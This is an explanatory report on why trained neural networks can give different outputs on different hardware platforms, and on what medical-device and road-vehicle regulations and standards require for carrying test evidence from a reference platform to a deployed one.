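# Assurance of deep learning in medical imaging and autonomous systems: why results must agree across platforms

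## Why one trained model can give different answers on different machines

Assurance is the work of showing, with evidence, that a system is fit for a stated use. When the system contains a deep neural network, much of that evidence comes from tests, because the network's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written line by line. A trained network is a chain of arithmetic operations and a large set of fixed numbers called weights. Inference means running the trained network on new input. Medical imaging software uses inference to flag suspicious scans, and automated vehicles use it to recognise pedestrians.

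A trained network's output depends on the platform it runs on as well as its weights and input, because computers round numbers during calculations and different computers round at different points. The platform is the combination of processor, driver, libraries, compiler, runtime (the program that loads and executes the network) and settings. Developers usually measure a network's performance on one platform, the reference platform, but hospitals and vehicles often run it on another, the target platform. Numerical variation is the difference in output between platforms when the network and input are the same. It is usually too small to matter, but it occasionally changes the label on an image, and the developer's test results then come from a system that behaves slightly differently from the one in use.

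### From the training server to the hospital and the car

A team might train an image classifier in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks, on a server with graphics processors (GPUs). Its weights would be 32-bit floating-point numbers, the usual default according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). The same design can learn to sort chest scans for medical imaging or road scenes for an autonomous system.

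To move the classifier out of PyTorch, the team exports it to ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format that describes a trained network as a graph of operations and its weights. The file specifies which operations to perform but not how a processor carries them out. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, add that some of ONNX's operator definitions lack critical details, and that ONNX does not define what happens when a result falls outside the range of the number format.

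On the hospital workstation, the runtime assigns each operation a kernel, the routine that carries it out on a given processor. One such operation is convolution, the sliding weighted sum that image networks mostly consist of. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's cuDNN library can time several convolution algorithms and keep the fastest, and that timing noise may lead to a different choice on the next run, even on the same machine. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (Li, 2025) lists this automatic tuning as one of four sources of discrepancy, along with the kernels themselves, the precision settings and the rewriting of the model's computation graph for speed. Spreading a large model over two GPUs adds another source, because the GPUs must split their sums and combine the parts.

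Automotive frameworks are lighter than training frameworks and support fewer functions. *Scalpel* (2025) traces some inconsistent outputs to parameters that stop matching when a model is converted from one to the other. Vehicle developers also commonly quantise the network, replacing its floating-point numbers with short integers, usually of 8 bits (INT8). Strictly speaking, quantisation produces a new model, so comparing the 32-bit model on a server with the 8-bit model on a vehicle computer measures the combined effect of changing the model and the platform. Shin (2026) separated these effects in *Is INT8 Portable?* by running the same quantised ONNX file on several devices, with the same scale factors for converting between integers and real values.

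### Rounding and the order of addition

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, equivalent to about seven decimal digits. After almost every operation, the processor must round the exact result to a number it can store. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (Lauter and Volkova, 2020) gives the standard model of this rounding, in which the computed result equals the exact result times (1 + εu), where ε lies between −1/2 and 1/2 and, for the 32-bit format, u = 2⁻²³. One operation therefore has a relative error of at most about 6 parts in 100 million.

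That is tiny, but it breaks a rule of school arithmetic. For example, a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits might have to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004.

- Grouped from the left, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004: the first sum is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00. The second sum is 1.004 again and rounds to 1.00 again. The answer is 1.00.
- Grouped from the right, 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004): the bracket gives 0.008 exactly, and 1.008 rounds to 1.01.

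Both machines rounded correctly at every step, but their rounding errors differed. The same thing happens on ordinary computers, only in a later digit. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) added √2, e and π in the two groupings and got sums that differ in the sixteenth significant digit.

A convolution with a 3-by-3 window over 256 channels sums 2,304 products for each number it outputs. Different processors may add these products in different orders, which can change the result because each addition can introduce rounding error. A simple loop computes ((x₀ + x₁) + x₂) + x₃, while a processor that handles two numbers at a time may compute (x₀ + x₂) + (x₁ + x₃). A GPU can split one sum over thousands of lanes and combine the partial sums in its own pattern, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026)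 describe in *OPEN-1B*. They also identify fused instructions as a cause. Many processors can multiply and add in one fused instruction that rounds once, whereas separate instructions round twice, and compilers for different hardware decide differently when to fuse.

Nothing currently obliges hardware makers to use the same order of operations. Each picks the order that runs fastest on its chips, and a common order would be slower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that a single device typically guarantees the same result from run to run, but no rule requires two GPU architectures to select the same kernel. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's cuDNN documentation lists no routine with bitwise reproducibility across architectures.

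### When a small change alters a decision

A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. The decision margin is the gap between the two highest scores. *MCEL* (2026), a method for training networks that tolerate errors, uses this margin to measure how much error a decision can withstand.

Suppose a change of platform moves each score by at most e. In the worst case the winner drops by e while its closest rival rises by e, so the margin shrinks by 2e. In symbols, with s for the winning score, c for the best rival and primes for the new platform:

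s′ − c′ ≥ (s − e) − (c + e) = (s − c) − 2e

The winning class cannot change as long as the decision margin exceeds 2e. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves this for small changes to the input, but the proof does not depend on where the change comes from.

Say that e = 0.05, so that 2e = 0.10.

| | Score for "nodule" | Score for "vessel" | Margin | Worst case on the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
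| Safe scan | 2.31 | 2.18 | 0.13 | 2.26 against 2.23 | "nodule" still wins |
| Unsafe scan | 2.31 | 2.24 | 0.07 | 2.26 against 2.29 | "vessel" may win |

The unsafe scan will not necessarily flip. If both scores rise by the same amount, for example, the answer stays the same. But e alone is not enough to rule out a flip. Software that compares one score with a fixed cut-off needs only half the margin, because the cut-off does not move. If the score is more than e from the cut-off, the answer cannot flip.

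Schlögl and colleagues show both situations on real processors. Their model labeled one image "Shirt" with confidence 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor, a harmless difference. It labeled another image "Shirt" at 0.50000011 on the Intel machines but "Coat" at 0.49999996 on the AMD machine. The second image comes from the group's work on boundary samples, inputs that researchers search for because they lie almost exactly between two classes. It proves that a flip can happen but provides very little evidence of how often ordinary images flip.

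The rule has two limits in practice. First, it is a guarantee only if an engineer has proved that no input moves a score by more than e. If e is just the largest difference seen on some test images, it is only an estimate for every other image. Second, the software may make decisions other than the final choice of class. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes, sorts them by score and discards the duplicates. In an example of Li's, a CPU and a GPU sorted the boxes differently and kept different ones, although the underlying numbers agreed to within 0.00001. A near-tie in the sorting is also a small decision margin, and a check on the final scores alone would not detect it.

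### Determinism, consistency, accuracy and robustness

Determinism means a platform gives the same output every time it gets the same input. Cross-platform consistency means different platforms give outputs that agree to a stated degree for the same input. The strictest standard is bit-exact agreement, in which the outputs are identical in every binary digit. A looser standard sets a tolerance, which is the largest difference between two platforms' outputs that the developer accepts.

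Each of the three-digit machines repeats its own answer, but the two disagree, since one always answers 1.00 and the other always answers 1.01. PyTorch's settings for deterministic operation likewise apply only within one platform, device and release, so results may still differ between releases or between CPU and GPU. A developer who runs a network a thousand times on one server and always gets the same answer still doesn't know whether the hospital's workstation will give that answer.

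Whether a model's output is deterministic also depends on the platform. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports an experiment with max_unpool2d, an operation that enlarges an array, on input with repeated position indices. Over 10,000 runs on each platform, NVIDIA hardware always produced the same output, while AMD hardware produced three different ones. A platform whose outputs vary in the seventh digit between runs is not deterministic, but its outputs can still stay within a tolerance of 0.001 of another platform's.

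Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, can hide disagreement between platforms. Shin ran the same INT8 classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 and on a desktop Intel processor. The two chose the same class for 958 of 1,000 images, so their disagreement rate (the share of inputs on which two platforms give different final decisions) was 4.2%. Accuracy was preserved because the changed answers went both ways and cancelled out. Similarly, two workstations that each misread 50 scans out of 1,000 have equal accuracy, but if they misread different scans, they disagree on 100 of the 1,000. A hospital might tolerate that, but it is a bigger problem for a vehicle in which two computers check each other, because a purely numerical disagreement could look like a fault in one of them.

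Platforms can also be consistent without being accurate. In Shin's study, two ARM processors that used the same integer kernel agreed on all 1,000 images, so they also made the same mistakes.

A model is robust if its answer survives a small change to the image while the platform stays the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, searched for tiny alterations to medical images that left a single-GPU reference correct but made a multi-GPU deployment wrong. With the image classifier ResNet-18 on two GPUs and one common serving framework, the search succeeded for 27% of images. A robustness test on the reference platform alone would have passed for all of these altered images. The 27% is the success rate of a deliberate search, not a failure rate for ordinary scans. Conversely, if an altered image fools a model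 on one of two bit-exact platforms, it will fool the model in the same way on the other.

### Carrying test evidence from one platform to another

Four terms from certification recur in every sector. Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that the system serves its intended use in real conditions. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the applicable rules, though regulators in some sectors call it approval or clearance. An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. ISO/IEC (2011) lists the parts of an assurance case as a top-level claim, an argument that connects the claim to evidence through subordinate claims, the evidence itself and the explicit assumptions. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the current edition, describes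 claims as assertions about a system's properties. NASA recommends that its projects keep AI out of safety-critical uses unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls.

Such a case for the chest-scan classifier might claim that the product finds at least 90% of nodules on the hospital's workstation, and cite a test on 2,000 scans as evidence. If the developer ran that test on the training server, the argument is incomplete, because evidence from the reference platform supports a claim about the target platform only if something links the two. This is the evidence-transfer problem, which aviation engineers know from older software. According to Valot and colleagues, the customary rule is to verify on the target unless an argument shows that verification done elsewhere remains valid there. EASA (2021), the European Union's aviation safety agency, made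 the same point about neural networks in a joint project with the company Daedalean: the performance guarantees must still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational platform.

One way to supply the link is for the developer to repeat the tests on the target. This requires no assumption about how closely the platforms agree, and it tests the implementation that people will use. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2026) did this at the end of their work in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based HelicopterWeight Estimator*. They checked the requirements of their weight-estimation network on the implementation itself, which they demonstrated on existing avionics computers.

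Repeating a test on a stored set of images often takes little time. The slowest processor in Shin's study needed 0.68 seconds per image for the 32-bit classifier, so it would take about nine and a half hours to process 50,000 images. Trials with radiologists or months of driving are much harder to repeat, and hardly anyone will do so for each new graphics card or software driver.

The alternative is replication, which means reproducing on the target platform the behaviour that the developer verified on the reference platform. In the simplest argument for this approach, the worst error on the target cannot exceed the worst error on the reference plus the largest difference between the two platforms. If the maximum permitted error is 4 units and the worst error on the reference is 3, the platforms may differ by up to 1 unit. An engineer can compare the platforms using only the reference outputs,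 without knowing the true answer for each input, and can therefore test as many unlabelled scans or road images as the device can process.

Bit-exact replication would make every test result valid on the new platform, but Valot and colleagues call it "a quite hard constraint". Under weaker levels of replication, the developer has to show that the remaining difference is harmless, which for a classifier means applying the margin rule again. The developer must also say for which inputs the difference stays that small. Valot and colleagues sampled the difference on their test set and concede that a test set may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for this. A set of scans chosen to represent patients can easily contain no images whose top two scores nearly tie, and those are the images on which the platforms would disagree.

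## What medical device rules ask of the machine a model runs on

Medical device rules require the maker of imaging software to show that the software performs as intended, and several also call for the maker to identify the hardware it runs on. The main US, EU and international texts do not mention rounding differences between processors, so an assessor who wants evidence that results agree across two platforms must base the request on a broader requirement. These requirements differ in legal force. The US quality system rule and the EU's Medical Device Regulation are law. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a recommendation, and a maker may comply with the law in another way. Standards such as IEC 62304 are voluntary, but makers commonly follow them to demonstrate compliance.

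### US submissions and the quality system rule

Before selling most diagnostic imaging software in the United States, a maker sends FDA a premarket submission describing the product and the evidence for it. FDA's final guidance on the software part of the submission, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), calls for a description of the software, including its hardware platforms, and a version history. In the history, the maker lists any differences between the tested and released versions and assesses whether they could affect safety or effectiveness.

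FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) also recommends reporting differences between the tested and released versions of the model inside the software. A maker who tests a 32-bit model and ships an 8-bit one would have to report the difference, because quantisation produces a new model. The recommendation does not clearly apply when a hospital runs the same model file on a different graphics card, because the model version has not changed.

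This second document is still a draft, which FDA issued for comment in January 2025. FDA put completing it on the lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that completing it had become a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

The draft's example of a model card, an optional summary sheet for users, has entries for the computational resources required and for acceptance testing at the local site. FDA also recommends that makers assess, where the risk justifies it, how robust a model is to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". A hospital replacing a graphics card is foreseeable, so this is probably the best basis in the draft for requesting a platform comparison. But the causes of declining performance that the draft suggests monitoring are changes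 in patients, input data and users, not new drivers or processors. It also warns that a skin-lesion app on a generic smartphone may be sensitive to changes in the image from the phone's camera, but does not mention that phones also have different processors.

The quality system rule gives a stronger reason to compare platforms. Until February 2026, it required makers to validate a device by testing production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. It now incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality management, which requires a maker to validate a representative product and record why it chose that product. Neither version mentions processors, but a maker who validated the chest-scan classifier only on a training server would need to explain in writing why the server represents the hospital's workstation. That explanation would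 naturally include a measured comparison of the two.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and the processor

FDA defines consistency most clearly in *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), its final guidance on software that takes measurements from images. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements agree when the conditions stay the same over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when conditions such as site, device or operator differ. The guidance covers quantities such as tumour volume but not categories, so it would apply to a tool that reports a nodule's size but not to one that only labels a spot "nodule" or "vessel".

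Repeatability in this sense differs from determinism. A radiographer who scans the same patient twice gets two slightly different images, because the patient moves and the scanner adds noise. A deterministic program can therefore report two different volumes, so poor repeatability may have nothing to do with the computer.

The definition of reproducibility is broad enough to include a change of processor, since "site, device, operator" is a list of examples, but FDA does not specifically ask for that change. Its list of typical error sources includes the scanner's manufacturer, model and software version. For the processing stage, it includes the algorithm's software version and non-deterministic algorithms, but not the computer's processor. This list is also open-ended, and FDA recommends that the assessment consider whatever factors can affect performance. A maker who knows that the processor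 changes the measurements should therefore vary it in the study, but one who has never checked for this effect would not learn from the guidance to do so.

A reproducibility study at five hospitals does not necessarily fill this gap. If one laboratory processes all the hospitals' scans on the same server, the study varies the scanner and the operator but not the computing platform. If each hospital runs the software on its own workstation, the platform also varies, but its effect is mixed with those of the scanner, the staff and the patients. To isolate the platform's effect, the maker has to process the same stored images on each platform.

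In the 2025 draft, FDA accepts that repeated measurements may be impractical when they would harm the patient, for example through radiation. That reason for excusing makers from precision studies also doesn't apply to such a comparison, because running a stored scan through a second computer exposes nobody to radiation.

The draft also takes the idea beyond measurements. It suggests summarising repeatability and reproducibility with the standard deviation of a continuous output, such as a probability score, and with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Suppose that three workstations give the same scan scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, a much larger spread than rounding usually causes. The mean is 0.51, the standard deviation is

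√[((−0.01)² + 0² + 0.01²) / 2] = 0.01,

and the coefficient of variation is about 2%. If the software flags scans that score above 0.30, all three workstations flag this one. If the cut-off is 0.505, one of them does not. The spread is the same in both cases, so a maker who reports only these two statistics could miss a changed decision. The disagreement rate would reveal it.

For measurements, numerical variation will often be small compared with the error a maker already allows. FDA gives the example of a lesion-sizing tool whose bias must be below 10% for lesions of 3 to 20 mm. For a 10 mm lesion, the limit is 1 mm, and a platform difference of 0.01 mm would be one hundredth of that. FDA expects stronger evidence when the user cannot correct the output. It also notes that a user who reviews a semi-automated measurement may catch a gross error but miss a small bias. A radiologist would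 be unlikely to notice a shift of a few hundredths of a millimetre, so any check for it has to come from the maker's tests.

### Software life-cycle records under IEC 62304

IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. *2023 FDA Guidance* (2023), a commentary by the consultancy Innolitics, says that FDA's software guidance embraces the standard. IEC 62304 sets no limit on how much results may differ between platforms, but it requires most of the records needed to investigate a difference.

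Many of these records concern "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term includes ready-made software not written for medical devices, such as PyTorch, an ONNX runtime or NVIDIA's cuDNN library. Under configuration management, the maker must record the name, manufacturer and exact version of each SOUP item in the product. The standard divides software into three safety classes according to the harm it could contribute to. In the upper two, the maker must also specify what each SOUP item must do and which hardware and system software it needs. The standard gives processor type as an example. The maker must also control compiler versions and build settings if they could affect the software.

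The standard also requires integration testing for the upper two classes, to check that the parts of the software work together. The maker must keep enough information to repeat each test. For an imaging product, a useful test would load the exported model into the chosen runtime and compare its scores with those from PyTorch. The standard does not prescribe this test, but it becomes necessary if the maker writes a requirement for the runtime such as "reproduce the reference scores to within 0.001".

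Version records alone may not be enough to identify the arithmetic a model used, because cuDNN's automatic tuning can select different kernels under the same library versions. A maker who wants to explain a difference in output should also log the tuning setting and, where possible, the selected kernel.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, gives more general guidance. Its ten principles of good machine learning practice, published in final form in January 2025, include sound software engineering, testing under clinically relevant conditions and monitoring after release. FDA's draft cites an earlier set of principles that FDA wrote with the Canadian and British regulators. Both sets cover patients, clinical settings and users, but not agreement between computing platforms. A maker could argue that clinically relevant conditions include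 the hospital's computer, but that is an inference, and the principles are not binding.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is more specific about hardware. Annex I requires makers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance in line with their intended use". The regulation does not define repeatability, but the most natural reading is that the same device should give the same result under the same conditions. This is close to determinism and does not by itself require two platforms to agree.

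Two other provisions cover the platforms the software will run on. Annex I requires the maker to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and security measures that the software needs to run as intended. Annex II, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, requires evidence that the software has been validated as used in the finished device. That evidence must address "all of the different hardware configurations" and, where applicable, the operating systems that the maker identifies in the information supplied with the product.

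Of all the medical provisions discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring evidence for each target platform. But "address" does not necessarily mean "test on", so a maker could run the full test on one configuration and use replication to argue that the results hold on the others. The amount of work also depends on how the hardware requirements are worded. If the instructions list three graphics cards, the maker has three configurations to address. If they specify "any graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory", the software may run on dozens of cards, including some released after testing. A minimum memory size ensures that the model fits on the card, but it does not control the order in which the card adds numbers.

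The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, which covers most diagnostic imaging software. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. The consistency requirement applies to performance rather than to individual outputs. Shin's classifier kept its accuracy across two processors but changed some of its decisions. A system like it could arguably satisfy the accuracy part of Article 15 while giving some patients a different answer on each machine.

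Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Numerical variation could count as an inconsistency, but the article does not mention it. The Act's documentation requirements are more concrete. The maker must describe the hardware the system is meant to run on and tell users what computing resources it needs.

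These duties do not apply to medical devices yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission had separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 15 would not apply to them directly. The Medical Device Regulation's requirements apply now in any case.

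### Who controls the platform

A maker can keep a platform fixed only if it controls that platform, which depends on how it supplies the software. The rules above make few distinctions between the three common supply arrangements, so the specifications in this table are inferences from the rules' general requirements.

| | Sold with its own hardware | Installed on the hospital's machines | Run in a cloud |
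|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the processor | The maker | The hospital, within the maker's requirements | The maker, from what the cloud provider offers |
| Who updates the driver | The maker | Usually the hospital's IT staff | The maker or the provider, depending on the service |
| What the maker should specify | The exact hardware and software build | Supported processors, drivers and operating systems | Permitted machine types, software versions and notice of changes |

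A maker that sells the software with its own hardware, for example as part of a scanner's console, can test the same build that it ships. The reference and target platforms may then be identical, so little evidence has to be transferred. The difficulty comes when a supplier discontinues the graphics card and the maker has to fit a different one.

On the hospital's machines, the maker can package its own runtime and libraries, but it usually relies on a driver that the hospital maintains, so a security update can change the platform without the maker knowing. A short list of supported configurations reduces this risk, especially if the software checks the processor and driver at startup and warns the user about an untested combination. The maker could also include a few stored scans with known outputs for hospital staff to run after installation. This would fit the local acceptance testing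 in FDA's example model card, although FDA does not describe this specific test.

When a model runs in the cloud, the hospital cannot see which processor or driver it uses. The maker can update every customer at once, which makes it easier to keep versions aligned. But a service that adds machines at busy times may use several generations of processor, so two scans of the same patient could run on different hardware within an hour. The maker can restrict the service to machine types it has tested, and it should record which type processed each scan. ISO 13485 also requires purchasing agreements, where applicable, to oblige suppliers to give notice before they make changes that affect whether their product meets the agreed requirements. A cloud provider would have to give notice of a new processor under this rule only if the maker has written the processor type into those requirements. The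 maker may also need to send FDA a new submission for the change. One option is a change plan agreed in advance, which FDA covers in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

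## What road vehicle standards ask

A carmaker has more control over the platform than most makers of medical software, because it chooses the vehicle's computer and installs the software on it. The reference and target platforms still differ, because engineers usually train and test a pedestrian detector in a data centre, while the car runs a version compiled for a smaller processor. No major road vehicle standard limits how far the outputs of the two versions may differ, but ISO 26262, the oldest of these standards, requires engineers to analyse the differences between the machine they tested on and the one in the car. The standards are voluntary, although carmakers often write them into supplier contracts. Separate laws govern whether the car may go on sale.

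### Which standard covers which failure

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electronics or software malfunction, such as when a camera's computer crashes. Its software part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk.

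ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI by tailoring ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and extending ISO 21448 to weaknesses in what the system has learned. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge, the first step is deciding which parts of the product can stay under ISO 26262 and which need ISO/PAS 8800.

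As of December 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but its replacement is being prepared. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, which contains guidelines, went to a vote in October. ISO/PAS 8800 has also been due for revision since February.

### ISO 26262 and the neural network compiler

ISO 26262 scales its requirements to the risk. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily the people involved could avoid harm. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) notes that the most rigorous practices apply at ASIL D.

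The requirement closest to the platform problem covers how engineers test software units, the smallest separately tested pieces of a program. Salay and Czarnecki's *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) quotes the 2011 edition, which required the test environment to match the target environment "as closely as possible". If engineers tested in a different environment, they had to analyse the differences in the code and the environment, and use that analysis to specify additional tests on the target. The 2018 edition instead requires a suitable test environment, but it keeps the analysis. Salay and Czarnecki reworded the neighbouring requirement on test coverage to suit machine learning but did not change this one.

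For a compiled network, the list of differences would include the processor, the number formats, the library versions and any operations the compiler has merged. A useful analysis would estimate how much each difference can change a detection score, rather than just noting, for example, that one system uses a workstation GPU and the other a vehicle processor. The extra tests could then focus on images whose scores are near the cut-off.

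Later in development, engineers test the complete software. *Achieving Safer Autonomy with ISO 26262 and Simulation-Based Testing*, by the test equipment vendor dSPACE, says these tests have to run on the target hardware. A common method is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the real vehicle computer receives simulated sensor signals. The test rig normally runs in real time, so one rig needs 1,000 hours to simulate 1,000 hours of driving. A data centre can process the same material much faster, which is why teams do most of their testing there and why the analysis of differences matters.

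ISO 26262 also recommends a back-to-back comparison, more strongly at ASIL C and D than at A and B. The method comes from model-based development, in which engineers design a function as a block diagram, simulate it and generate code from it. They then feed the same inputs to the diagram and the code and compare the outputs. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) applies this method to a lane-detecting network, comparing the training model with the runtime model. ISO 26262 does not give a tolerance for this comparison. Agreement to within 0.001 might be ample for a steering angle in degrees, but a difference that small could move a score of 0.5004 below a cut-off of 0.5. Even perfect agreement shows only that the compiler has preserved the network, including any mistakes in it.

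### How far to trust the compiler

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) includes requirements on confidence in software tools. Engineers first assess whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one, as a neural network compiler clearly could. They then judge how likely the development process is to prevent or catch such an error, which determines the tool confidence level (TCL).

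| Confidence that the process would prevent or catch the compiler's error | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| High | TCL1 | No qualification of the compiler |
| Medium | TCL2 | Qualification |
| Low | TCL3 | Qualification, with stricter methods at the higher ASILs |

Qualification means collecting evidence that the tool is fit for its purpose, for example by testing it against its own requirements or evaluating how its supplier developed it. If a team only checks that the compiled detector starts up, the compiler would probably be rated TCL3. If the team compares every compiled release with the training model on a large and varied set of images, it can argue for TCL2 or even TCL1. This back-to-back comparison can therefore reduce the work of qualifying the compiler.

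Even a fully qualified compiler can change a detection. Adding numbers in a different order is a legitimate optimisation, so neither the tool's supplier nor its assessor has to treat the changed result as an error. The same caution applies to certified tools. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, contrasts TensorFlow, a framework for building and training networks, with TensorRT, NVIDIA's converter for fast inference, which it describes as certified. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report in full. A certificate is a reason to trust the converter, but it does not guarantee that the converted network will give the same scores as the original.

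### A missed pedestrian without a fault

Suppose a model scores a pedestrian at 0.503 on the workstation and 0.498 in the car, with a cut-off of 0.50. The car misses the pedestrian the workstation detected, although both processors rounded correctly and the compiler worked as its supplier intended. This miss fits most naturally under ISO 21448 because there is no identifiable malfunction.

Under ISO 21448, engineers look for triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the system and can lead to a hazard. Here the condition is whatever made the score so low, perhaps dusk or a parked van hiding the person's legs. The change of platform only determined which side of the cut-off the score fell on. Making the two platforms agree would restore this detection, but the detector would remain unreliable in similar scenes. Adding training images taken at dusk might help more.

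A conversion error can produce the same miss. If a parameter no longer matches after conversion, as in some of the cases *Scalpel* found, the software has a systematic fault and ISO 26262 covers the miss. Engineers cannot tell which standard applies until they find the cause.

A written tolerance may also change how a shift in scores is classified. If the software requirements say that the compiled scores must stay within 0.001 of the reference, a shift of 0.005 violates a requirement, and the team has a reason under ISO 26262 to treat it as a fault. Without that requirement, the same shift would not be a violation. This is an inference from how the standards divide the work, but it is a good reason to write the tolerance down early.

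### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply the tolerance either. According to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed process or product requirements. The document focuses on helping each project build its own assurance argument.

The document's table of contents has no heading on model conversion. Evidence about a compiled network would fit best under the headings on testing the AI component, integrating the AI system, and comparing virtual with physical tests. A separate chapter covers confidence in AI development frameworks and tools. ISO 26262 already addresses confidence in compilers, and this chapter extends that to frameworks such as PyTorch.

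The safety requirements for the AI system are probably the best place to specify the platform. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points for these requirements, which include the system's functions, the range of inputs, the results of safety analyses and weaknesses found in operation. A team could require the detector to find at least 98.5% of pedestrians within 40 metres when running on the vehicle's computer. A test in the data centre would then be sufficient evidence only if the team also showed that the result holds on the vehicle's computer.

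A target such as 98.5% has to be derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes this risk has already been translated into performance targets for the AI component. It argues that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves under some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Without a limit on how many pedestrians the detector may miss, there is no basis for deciding how many extra misses the compiler may cause.

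### TR 5469, TS 22440 and UL 4600

TR 5469 covers all industries and contains guidance rather than requirements. It separates the trained model, which needs AI-specific methods, from lower layers that existing safety standards can handle, such as machine code and the software that translates a model into executable code. Numerical variation fits this division badly because it arises in the lower layers but causes harm through the model's decisions.

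Three other parts of the report are relevant:

- On quantisation and other ways of compressing a network, it calls for careful analysis of the risk of performance loss. That would catch a drop in accuracy, but changed decisions that cancel out could slip through.
- Its automotive example, a camera system that uses a deep neural network, names seven desirable properties. Agreement between platforms is not one of them. The nearest is robustness, which the report phrases as "Can small perturbations (malicious or not) change output?"
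- It recommends running the same scenarios at every level of simulation, from a model alone to the real hardware, and backing up simulated results with real-world tests. However realistic the simulated street, a detector running on a data centre GPU is still running on the reference platform. Repeating some scenarios on the vehicle's computer would expose the difference.

The report also lists diverse hardware as a protection against shared failures, although two redundant computers may then disagree for purely numerical reasons.

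Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to turn guidance into requirements. The first part sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

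UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety, and an independent assessment of it. The standard lists many topics that the case should cover but sets no pass marks for the vehicle's performance. If the case supports the claim "the detector finds pedestrians reliably" with a test report from a workstation, the assessor can therefore ask why the result holds in the car. The maker may answer with either a repeated test or a replication argument.

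### Type approval and self-certification

In the European Union, Japan and many other places, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, a system called type approval. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, which do not include ISO 26262 or UL 4600. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve cars before sale, but it can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

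The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. The accuracy and robustness requirements of its AI Act do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that already includes cars.

On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules are in two texts because countries with type approval and countries without it work under different treaties. The United Nations (2026) sent the type-approval text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, to that treaty's members on July 30, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. As of early December, it is still pending and could come into force at the end of January 2027.

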